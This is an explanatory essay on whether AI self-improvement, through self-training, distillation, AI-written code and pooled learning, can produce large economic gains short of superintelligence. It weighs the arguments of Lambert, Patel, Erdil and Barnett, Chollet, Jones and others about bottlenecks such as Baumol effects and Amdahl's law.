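# Whether AI systems can improve themselves in economically important ways without superintelligence

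## What self-improvement means and how its strengths differ

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is any process in which an AI system's output or work makes that system or its successor better. Computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, for most of that time as a distant possibility. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still described its strong form as purely theoretical.

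Milder forms of self-improvement are now routine. AI models write training material for other models, help choose which web pages the next model will learn from, and write much of the code at the companies that build them. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. By September, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude could carry out most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

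Self-improvement exists, but people disagree about how far it goes, and in particular about whether it can matter a great deal in practice while AI stays well short of superintelligence. Much of that disagreement is about how models learn.

### How a language model learns

Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. Suppose a model, asked for 17 × 24, gives the right answer, 408, on 40 percent of tries, 398 on 15 percent, and various other numbers on the rest. A single try fails 60 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten tries is right is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99 percent. Researchers measure this with pass@k,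 the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Each training step shifts them slightly to make the model more likely to produce some target text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the target text is mostly human writing. Later stages use smaller sets of chosen examples, or rewards.

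In self-training, a model produces its own training targets. In one such loop, described in *Recursive Improvement* (Kellogg, 2025), a model writes questions and answers, a majority vote filters them, the model trains on what remains, and the loop repeats. In the multiplication example, the vote picks the correct answer, 408, and training raises its probability from 40 percent towards 100 percent. This is called sharpening, which means moving a model's probability towards answers it already rates highly. It makes the model more reliable, although 408 was already its most probable answer. If 398 had been the most probable answer, the same loop would have made the model reliably wrong.

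A verifier, which is anything that checks an answer, can prevent that. It can be a test suite for software, a proof checker, a simulator, a person, or the model itself. A pocket calculator would show that 408 is correct even if the model rated it tenth. Verifiers differ a lot in quality. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while a model that grades its own work may repeat its original mistake. Self-grading can still help when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a crossword. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

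Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic verifier to score a model's attempts during training. In a common version, the model attempts a problem several times, and the verifier gives each attempt a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If four attempts in ten are right, the average is 0.4, so each right attempt is weighted +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. If all ten are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

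Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Distillation uses such text to train one model to reproduce the output of another model, often a larger or slower one. The aim is usually to get nearly the same answers for less money. Distillation is the clearest example of redistribution of knowledge, which means making knowledge that already exists, in a model or in people, available more reliably, more cheaply or in more places, without discovering anything new.

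Models can also improve their successors by selecting human text for training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes one case, the dataset FineWeb-Edu. Its makers had one of Meta's Llama models grade web pages for educational value, then used the grades to train a filter. Training on the filtered pages raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 12 percent over unfiltered text. The paper uses "self-improvement" more narrowly, for loops that run without continuing human correction and build on their own earlier rounds. That definition would leave out most of what happens at Anthropic, where engineers still direct and review the work, so the wider definition is more useful for questions about the economy.

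### Four strengths of self-improvement

One way to tell weak self-improvement from strong is to ask what would happen to the pace of progress if an AI company held its staff and computing power constant but let its models keep helping with research.

A *one-off gain* happens once and then stops. One example is a gain from improving kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if kernels run at 50 percent of their possible efficiency, no AI can more than double it. Doubling it would still be worth a lot to a company that spends billions on chips. Fortune (2026) reports a smaller example. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, let an AI agent work overnight with autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the agent ran 37 experiments and delivered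 a 19 percent performance gain. The agent was not refining its own training, so this was self-improvement only in a loose sense. A single night's result also doesn't show whether a second night would have added anything.

A *fading gain* repeats, but it gets smaller each time. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, with the gain reaching zero after a few more passes. Even if every pass kept yielding 15 percent as much as the one before, the total speedup would only approach about 24 percent, most of it from the first pass.

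In an *input-driven acceleration*, progress speeds up partly because of AI's help, but the speed-up lasts only while companies keep adding people, chips or data, so it would fade under the freeze. Cunningham and colleagues note that in older technologies, from agriculture to semiconductors, even steady growth has taken ever more research effort. AI companies have been adding inputs too, and total staff at the leading ones grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

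Those growing inputs make current evidence hard to interpret. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, but attaches "substantial uncertainty" to that share, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is right, self-improvement already produces more than small one-off savings. The estimate does not show what would happen at Anthropic if those inputs were frozen.

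"Outside" inputs such as chips also depend partly on AI, because better models bring in revenue that buys chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop that can speed up a single company's progress without a large effect on the wider economy.

In a *self-sustaining acceleration*, progress would keep speeding up even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs were frozen, because each better model would speed up work on the next by more than the rising difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down. Such an acceleration could still be temporary. If AI speeds up only some parts of model development, the remaining parts eventually limit the overall rate, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

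Self-sustaining acceleration can continue without reaching infinity by a fixed date, although writers often conflate the two. Let A be the level of AI technology. If A grows at a rate equal to A, growth is exponential and its percentage rate is constant. If A grows at a rate equal to A², then starting from 1 it follows 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. In intermediate cases, such as a rate of A × log A, the percentage rate keeps climbing but A stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that forecasters have neglected these intermediate cases, and that growth to infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Growth to infinity would require the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, and a training run that takes weeks is far from that.

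### "Recursive self-improvement" and its rival definitions

Public debate mostly uses one phrase, "recursive self-improvement", for nearly everything on this scale. In a research note, two researchers at METR sorted the ways people use it. Everyone they list agrees that the phrase refers to models' capabilities feeding back into how models improve, but the researchers found three answers to how much feedback it takes.

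Some people count any feedback as recursive self-improvement. The clearest case is Karpathy, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time," and counted compilers, Google Search and code editors as part of the same process. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) applies the phrase whenever AI systems help to train their successors. On this reading, recursive self-improvement is not new, and even a one-off gain qualifies.

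Others, such as Favaro and Clark, reserve the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. They write that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. The same article also uses the phrase for AI that merely speeds up AI research, which Anthropic says is already happening. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' work (Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

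In the strictest sense, self-improvement requires feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives three conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*: the loop must be closed, each round must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not erode the gains. Lambert expects friction to erode them, and proposes the term "lossy self-improvement" for what is happening now.

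METR lists the community site LessWrong among those whose definitions accept any feedback, which seems wrong, or at least a loose reading. LessWrong's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires that a system improve its ability to improve itself, and it treats a plain series of self-improvements as something weaker. Yampolskiy makes the same distinction, requiring a system that "gets better at getting better".

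Autonomy and acceleration are separate properties, and treating one as proof of the other causes much confusion. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow because good ideas had become harder to find or it lacked chips for experiments. Another could keep people in charge of every decision and see progress accelerate for years. Headlines about "recursive self-improvement" are therefore uninformative unless the reader knows which property the writer means. Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues drop the phrase as a technical term and ask only whether an acceleration would sustain itself.

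### Superintelligence and economic importance

Superintelligence has competing definitions too, though they differ less. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and argued that it would design still better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers used a stricter definition, requiring a machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. All three describe AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field.

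Breadth is the hardest part of that definition to meet, because a system can be superhuman at one valuable task and still be nowhere near superintelligent. At each model release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026 its best model made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the model still did far better than people do. In the essay that reports this test, Anthropic also finds large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

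Self-improvement is economically important if it measurably affects cost, output, revenue or productivity, in one firm or a whole economy. A higher benchmark score or more code is not enough by itself. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could advance rapidly without similar progress in broad ones. Self-improvement does not have to produce anything new to be economically important. For example, a distilled model that answers the same questions at a tenth of the price may matter a great deal to customers.

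Some people think self-improvement can deliver large practical gains without superintelligence, because making existing knowledge cheaper and more reliable is already very valuable. Sceptics expect the practical gains to stay small, limited by weak feedback and by the parts of the economy that AI does not speed up. A third group doubts that the process would stop at useful tools, because they expect systems good enough to transform AI research to go on to build superintelligence. The three groups disagree about whether a model can learn anything new from its own output, whether the gains reach the economy, and whether those gains lead to further gains.

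## The case that large practical gains need no superintelligence

Most paid work applies knowledge that somebody already has. A tax adviser or a programmer connecting a shop's website to its warehouse rarely discovers anything new. Customers pay them to apply the right knowledge correctly, when it is needed, at an affordable price. An AI system could do much of this work by bringing existing knowledge to people who need it, without producing any idea new to humanity.

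Redistribution takes four forms, and they run out at different points.

### Four ways to redistribute knowledge

The simplest way to get a large practical gain is to make a model do reliably what it now does only sometimes. Suppose an agent has to reconcile a set of invoices in 20 steps, and any wrong step ruins the result. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it finishes correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If it improves to 99 percent per step, without learning any new facts, that probability rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The expected number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate, so it falls from 2.8 to 1.2.

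That drop can decide whether anyone uses the agent, because somebody usually has to check each attempt. Suppose a run costs $1, checking it costs $10, and a person would do the whole job for $20. The 95 percent agent would then cost about $31 per correct result, which is more than the person charges, while the 99 percent agent would cost about $13.

These gains soon level off on any one task. At 99.9 percent per step, the 20-step task already succeeds 98 percent of the time, so there is little room left for improvement. Longer tasks leave more room. A 200-step task succeeds about once in 28,500 tries at 95 percent per step, 13 percent of the time at 99 percent, and 82 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. Real agents can do better or worse than these figures. They catch and repair some of their mistakes, but their mistakes are often related. An agent that misreads one invoice format will probably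 misread it on every attempt, so retrying doesn't fix the error and sharpening would only reinforce it.

A second form turns slow, laborious thinking into fast answers that take little computation. Several people may spend months drafting, checking and arguing over a scientific paper, but the finished text shows almost none of that work. A model trained on such texts learns to produce them directly, without drafts. A large enough model could write in one pass, in minutes, what a careful team writes in weeks. Distillation can similarly train a model to give directly the answers it first reached through lengthy reasoning.

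Distillation replaces working-out with recall only for questions that resemble ones somebody has worked out before, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in producing each token. Most adults remember that 3 × 7 is 21, but nobody remembers the remainder from dividing one 300-digit number by another. A language model can't produce that remainder from recall either, and has to work through the steps or call a calculator.

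Spreading what one model has learned to others is already a routine part of building models. Interconnects describes how Microsoft built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by training three specialists from the same partly trained model, using reinforcement learning in a different area for each. Microsoft then combined their skills by training a single model on the specialists' written reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. A surgeon with thirty years of practice has no comparable way to pass on that skill. Once the combined model can do everything the specialists can, this method produces no further gains until a specialist learns something more.

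The last form makes expert knowledge available to everyone. Tutoring, medical advice and legal advice are expensive, so many people who would benefit go without. An AI adviser that is occasionally wrong may be better than none, at least where its mistakes do little harm. How much this adds to the economy depends on how much more people buy as the price falls. Demand for advice would probably grow several times over and then flatten, because each person can use only so much. Demand for software should flatten later, because programmers build new programs on top of old ones.

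### A ceiling set by human text

One argument that improvement might stop short of superintelligence, or at least slow down a lot, is that models are pretrained on human text. A bigger model predicts that text better. But a model that perfectly imitated an ordinary person would be only as capable as that person, and the internet contains nothing by anyone far cleverer than the cleverest humans. So rapid improvement towards the level of the best human writing need not continue past it.

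Existing internet text cost AI companies almost nothing, because people had already written it. To go further, models would have to write their own training text, and the cost of that rises quickly. Suppose each generation is k times as capable as the last, and that this takes a model k times as large. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how much text a language model of a given size should train on, the new generation needs k times as much text. The model that writes the text also costs k times as much to run per word, so the total cost rises by a factor of k². With k = 2, each generation's text costs four times as much as the previous generation's. If computing power only doubles in the meantime, preparing each new generation takes twice as long as the last, for example one year, then two, then four.

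On these assumptions, AI would remain somewhat more capable than the best humans for a long time, and it would be cheap to run and available in any number. Scientific and economic progress would still be very fast, even without runaway self-improvement.

However, the exponents are guesses. If each smarter generation improved chips by much more than a factor of k, the k² would hardly matter. The premise about imitation is also weaker than it appears. To predict the results section of a physics paper, a model has to predict how the experiment came out, which depended on physics rather than on the physicist's intelligence. Human text can therefore contain information about the world that no human has worked out.

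Human text no longer limits models to the human level where answers are easy to check. Patel (2026), explaining a recent shift to expecting superintelligence by 2030, reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. No one had written that proof for a model to imitate. Human text may still hold models near the human level for some years where checking an answer is slow or expensive, as in medicine or management. Such work makes up far more of the economy than mathematics does.

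A ceiling on self-improvement could turn out only to delay superintelligence. Developers could let a model think for a long time about each question, train the next model on the best results, and repeat. Nobody knows how far that would go. If it worked slowly, the world would get several years of large practical gains before superintelligence, which is a weaker conclusion than many people want to draw from this argument.

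### Friction inside the laboratories

Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how AI companies work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, Lambert calls current models good enough for many extremely valuable kinds of knowledge work and allows that AI might soon stand in for most remote workers. But Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, for three reasons.

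The research that AI can automate is narrow. Agents are good at reducing a single metric, such as a model's error on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. Lambert saw a similar promise fail during a doctorate from 2017 to 2022, when there was great excitement about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed researchers' jobs.

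Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who goes from writing code alone to directing three or four agents gains a lot, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy. Hardly anyone can think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, since copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert applies Amdahl's law, from computer architecture. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/n). With p at 80 percent, ten workers make the job about 3.6 times faster and a thousand make it almost 5 times faster, but the speedup can't exceed 5 however many workers are added.

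The remaining constraint is that people decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks this will always slow progress slightly, because no company will let an unsupervised AI system control billions of dollars of computing power.

Given these frictions, Lambert expects the levelling-off to come after two stages of automation: engineering, which is under way, and routine experiments on model design, which come next. Lambert sees no simple stage after that, because a new paradigm requires discovery, and the models are mostly good at synthesis and execution. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, still held this position in October. By then Lambert fully agreed that models would be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, but maintained that this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature."

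Amdahl's law is hard to dispute, but it is uncertain how large p, the share of the work that AI can speed up, is and whether it will stay constant. Lambert assumes that the intuition of the best few researchers will remain the bottleneck, and supports this mainly with experience of the work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled is consistent with that assumption, since 2 is well below a cap of 5, but it does show that friction has not yet cancelled most of the gain.

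### Copies that pool what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel's earlier argument, in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), starts with a reason to doubt the value of today's models. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast. They were passable at tasks such as tidying transcripts, but they didn't improve with practice as a human editor does. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

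Much of what makes a worker useful is knowledge of one company, one set of customers or one boss's preferences, and it appears in no training text. This is a problem for the view that redistribution alone will transform the economy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gives the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. Developers could train a model to do that, but they would need another training run for the way the next laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the next small task. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (November 2026) observed that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems and still couldn't do a video editor's job.

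The optimistic half of the argument assumes that models can learn at work. Human workers learn separately and take much of what they learn with them when they leave. Copies of a model could combine their lessons, so a thousand copies working for a year would gain a thousand years of experience. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how a company could duplicate its best engineer, including skills and unwritten know-how, or a whole team that works well together. A central model could also send out specialised copies and absorb what each had learned. None of this requires any single copy to be cleverer than a talented person. Patel gave only a 25 percent chance that the essay was roughly right about how firms of such AIs would work.

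By December 2025 Patel had given two reasons for the gains to level off. First, the copies' experiences would overlap. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. If their combined knowledge grew with the square root of the number of copies, a million copies would learn only about 32 times as much as a thousand. Second, learning on the job would arrive in stages, and rivals would copy each advance, so no company would get far ahead. Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years.

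Pooling might not stop short of superintelligence, however. Patel's June essay suggested that an AI able to learn this way "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even with no further improvement in its algorithms. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon run training jobs of 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. At that scale, a model that learned as much from each operation as a person does would end up vastly superhuman. Greenblatt concluded that AI will probably keep learning less efficiently than people for a while and make up for it with volume.

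Pooling convincingly explains how merely human-level workers could produce enormous gains. It gives a reason to expect those gains to stop there only if copies learn slowly or expensively, and better learning methods would remove that limit.

### Broad automation or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett supply the best numbers for this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work, contrary to the common belief that it will matter mainly by speeding up research and development.

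Erdil and Barnett's evidence is a breakdown of American growth. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour of work) rose by about 1.9 percent a year. Research funded by private firms accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research contributed about as much again. Together, the two account for roughly 20 percent of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means more equipment per worker. Much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how, which are all similar to redistribution.

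They then compare the effects of more labour and more research on US output. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent. They put the elasticity for research at around a fifth of that. Even if research caused all the growth that added labour and equipment can't explain, an assumption they consider unsupported, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

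The 20 percent figure comes from growth accounting, which credits a new machine to capital even though somebody had to invent it. A country that only bought more of its 1988 equipment would have hit diminishing returns long ago, and Erdil and Barnett agree that new technology is essential for long-run growth. Their numbers are better evidence about where the next million AI workers would add most than about what would happen if research stopped.

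They also expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, because research takes more than reasoning. Of 14 tasks that a US government-sponsored survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only 6 could be done by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others require laboratory work, equipment or close work with other people. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

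Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research is no exception, even though so much of it happens on computers, because new ideas need experiments and experiments need chips. How far extra researchers can make up for missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is 1 or more, enough researchers can compensate. Nobody has a good estimate for AI, but one estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. In a standard model with that value and equal weight on researchers and chips, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research output only about fivefold if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

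Erdil and Barnett think AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work, whereas Lambert expects it to level off near its present kind of ability. They also think economic growth might become at least ten times faster than today. But they expect the improvement that AI can get from research alone to level off. Further improvement would then require more chips, and producing those would require a larger economy.

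Critics can accept all the growth figures and still dispute which work will be automated first. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so companies have a strong incentive to replace them even while AI workers are expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a thousand bad ideas do little harm if one is excellent. Few regulations stand in the way, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. Share of output is also not the only measure of importance. A government that automated chip design, cyber operations and weapons research first might gain more power than one that automated retail, even if retail added more to GDP. Better chip designs would also ease the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett rely on in their argument.

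So far, the evidence on the order of events favors the critics. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, according to Patel, and nothing in the wider economy has changed that fast. Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that coding tools had not dramatically sped up science, but they wrote that before METR's estimate. Neither Claude's larger share of research nor METR's estimate affects their growth accounting, however, and a company can automate its own research early and still earn most of its money from ordinary office work.

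Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind. In a conversation Patel hosted in late November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would set off runaway software improvement over the next three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance of the runaway above 50 percent.

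## The case that the practical gains will stay small

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates, but both expect AI to transform the economy. Sceptics think self-improvement will either stop early or continue but change ordinary economic life much less than the test scores suggest. Few of them expect no gains. Some would accept a comparison with electricity, so "small" here means small compared with a tenfold jump in economic growth.

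### Bootstrapping stops

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions that a chip can run. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own source code, which programmers call bootstrapping. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI to bootstrapping in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was arguing against the fear of programs "designing better and better versions of themselves without end".

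Bootstrapping, in which a compiler translates its own source code, can make the compiler faster. Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a better compiler and translates it with an old one that runs slowly and produces slow programs. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler built it. When it translates its own source code, the resulting compiler is fast too. A third pass gives exactly the same program as the second, and so does every later pass. Any further gain requires somebody to write better source code.

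Some AI loops behave this way. Once majority voting has trained a model to answer 408 every time, another round adds nothing. But Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while a compiler doesn't write any of its own source code. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post replying to Chiang, adds that a machine-learning model, unlike a compiler, can use as much computing power as it is given. That is true, but the chips come from outside the model, so this better explains why AI companies can keep improving their models than how a model could improve itself alone.

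François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued more broadly in a November 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture as well as a brain. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would probably have learned only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and never learned to read. People with extremely high IQs today don't have proportionally exceptional achievements. Chollet concluded that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". On this view, a cleverer AI in the same surroundings would soon run into the same limits.

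In an interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*), Chollet called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. The main example is science, where better tools and knowledge ought to speed up further discovery. In a 2017 essay, Chollet judged that physics nevertheless advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

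Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts a self-improvement loop, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but sees no reason it should need much. Human players built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook them after three days of playing against itself. He also argues that the differences between people don't show how far intelligence can go, because human brains are all nearly alike, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what humans could do.

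Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. He therefore accepts that bottlenecks could remove 95 percent of the speedup, though a 50-fold gain would still be enormous.

Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky because its rules give a program everything it needs to practise, including a way to tell who won. The claim in Chollet's essay that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920 is hard to maintain now that an AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. But mathematics depends less on the outside world than almost any other field. Even with a cleverer model, a drug trial still needs patients and years of waiting to see how their tumours respond.

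If Chiang is right, the gains from self-improvement with the same people, chips and data should shrink and soon stop. Later rounds that produced gains as large as the early ones would be evidence against this. Chollet's argument instead implies rapid progress where AI can test its ideas on a computer, but little where it has to wait for real-world results.

### The slowest sector sets the pace

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that when productivity grows unevenly, the sectors that fail to improve can hold back the whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI engineer Zhengdong Wang, illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI made writing 100 times faster but did nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size.

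That figure follows if people want exactly one think-piece with every building. Before the speedup, 50 of 100 workers write and 50 build, and they produce 50 of each. Afterward, one writer can keep up with 99 builders, so nearly all the writers move into construction and output rises from 50 pairs to 99. Even if writing needed no workers, output could not pass 100 pairs.

The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between goods. At σ = 0, people buy goods in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more they switch to whatever has become cheaper. If the two sectors start with equal shares of spending and workers can move freely between them, the economy grows by a factor of (½ × 100^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)). The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but the factor approaches 10 as σ approaches 1.

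| Elasticity of substitution | Growth when writing is 100 times faster | Growth if writing is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | about 50 times | no limit |

A twofold gain is therefore the most pessimistic result this set-up allows, though according to a footnote in The Gradient, the number depends on demand. It also depends on the starting shares of spending. If writing accounted for only 2 percent of spending and goods were consumed in fixed proportions, making writing free would make the economy just 2 percent larger.

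History suggests an elasticity below 1. As televisions and food became much cheaper to produce, people spent a growing share of their income on health care and education, which did not become cheaper. The economist Charles Jones (2026) makes the same point with computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observing that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

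Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential. Even if the output of every task but one were unlimited, total output would only equal the output of that one task. They fitted the model to American data going back to 1950 and ran it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If growth rises steadily to that rate from today's 2 percent or so, Americans in 2075 would be about 13 percent richer than if it had stayed the same. If the whole economy instead comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060, when the last human tasks disappear.

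Those two futures are so far apart that we can't conclude much from the model alone. One of its inputs is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in which year, and they admit that the result is a "heroic measurement".

The best reply to Baumol comes from the same paper. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs, and most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth it had by 2023. Baumol's effect is severe when the set of tasks people do is fixed, but that set kept shrinking over those seven decades. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which, under certain conditions, automation spreads to new tasks fast enough to outweigh the Baumol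 effect throughout. Bayesian Investor makes the practical version of this objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones considers.

The Gradient argues, much as Erdil and Barnett do, that research has bottlenecks of its own, which would hinder any plan to automate it first and then use it to clear the others. Even if AI summarises the existing papers, someone still has to pipette fluids into test tubes to produce new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI research itself, where growth slows as the remaining human tasks become the limit.

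Baumol's effect is a much better argument against explosive growth than against large practical gains. Even the toy economy of think-pieces and buildings doubles in size, and the United States economy takes about 35 years to double at 2 percent growth. If the argument is right, whatever AI does well should become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, money and workers should move to the things it does badly, and national productivity should rise far more slowly than AI's abilities. A broad surge in productivity while people still did many essential tasks would be evidence that substitution is easier than Baumol's followers think.

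### Use spreads slowly, and people still run the loop

Even a technology that could improve every sector must first be adopted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not rule out an enormous effect. They reject treating AI as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity".

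Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, restated the case in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). He said a technology goes through four stages: better methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations rearrange themselves around it. Adaptation is the slowest stage and takes decades. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the old gears and belts, which didn't work. The large gains came after they realised that electricity can go anywhere in a building, so they could lay out the floor around an assembly line. That change took 40 years and required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has hardly begun, even in software.

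Software also shows why quick adoption may not bring quick gains. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. Coding agents speed up only the writing and debugging, perhaps a third of the total. By Amdahl's law, even if that third took no time, a programmer would finish the whole job only 1.5 times faster.

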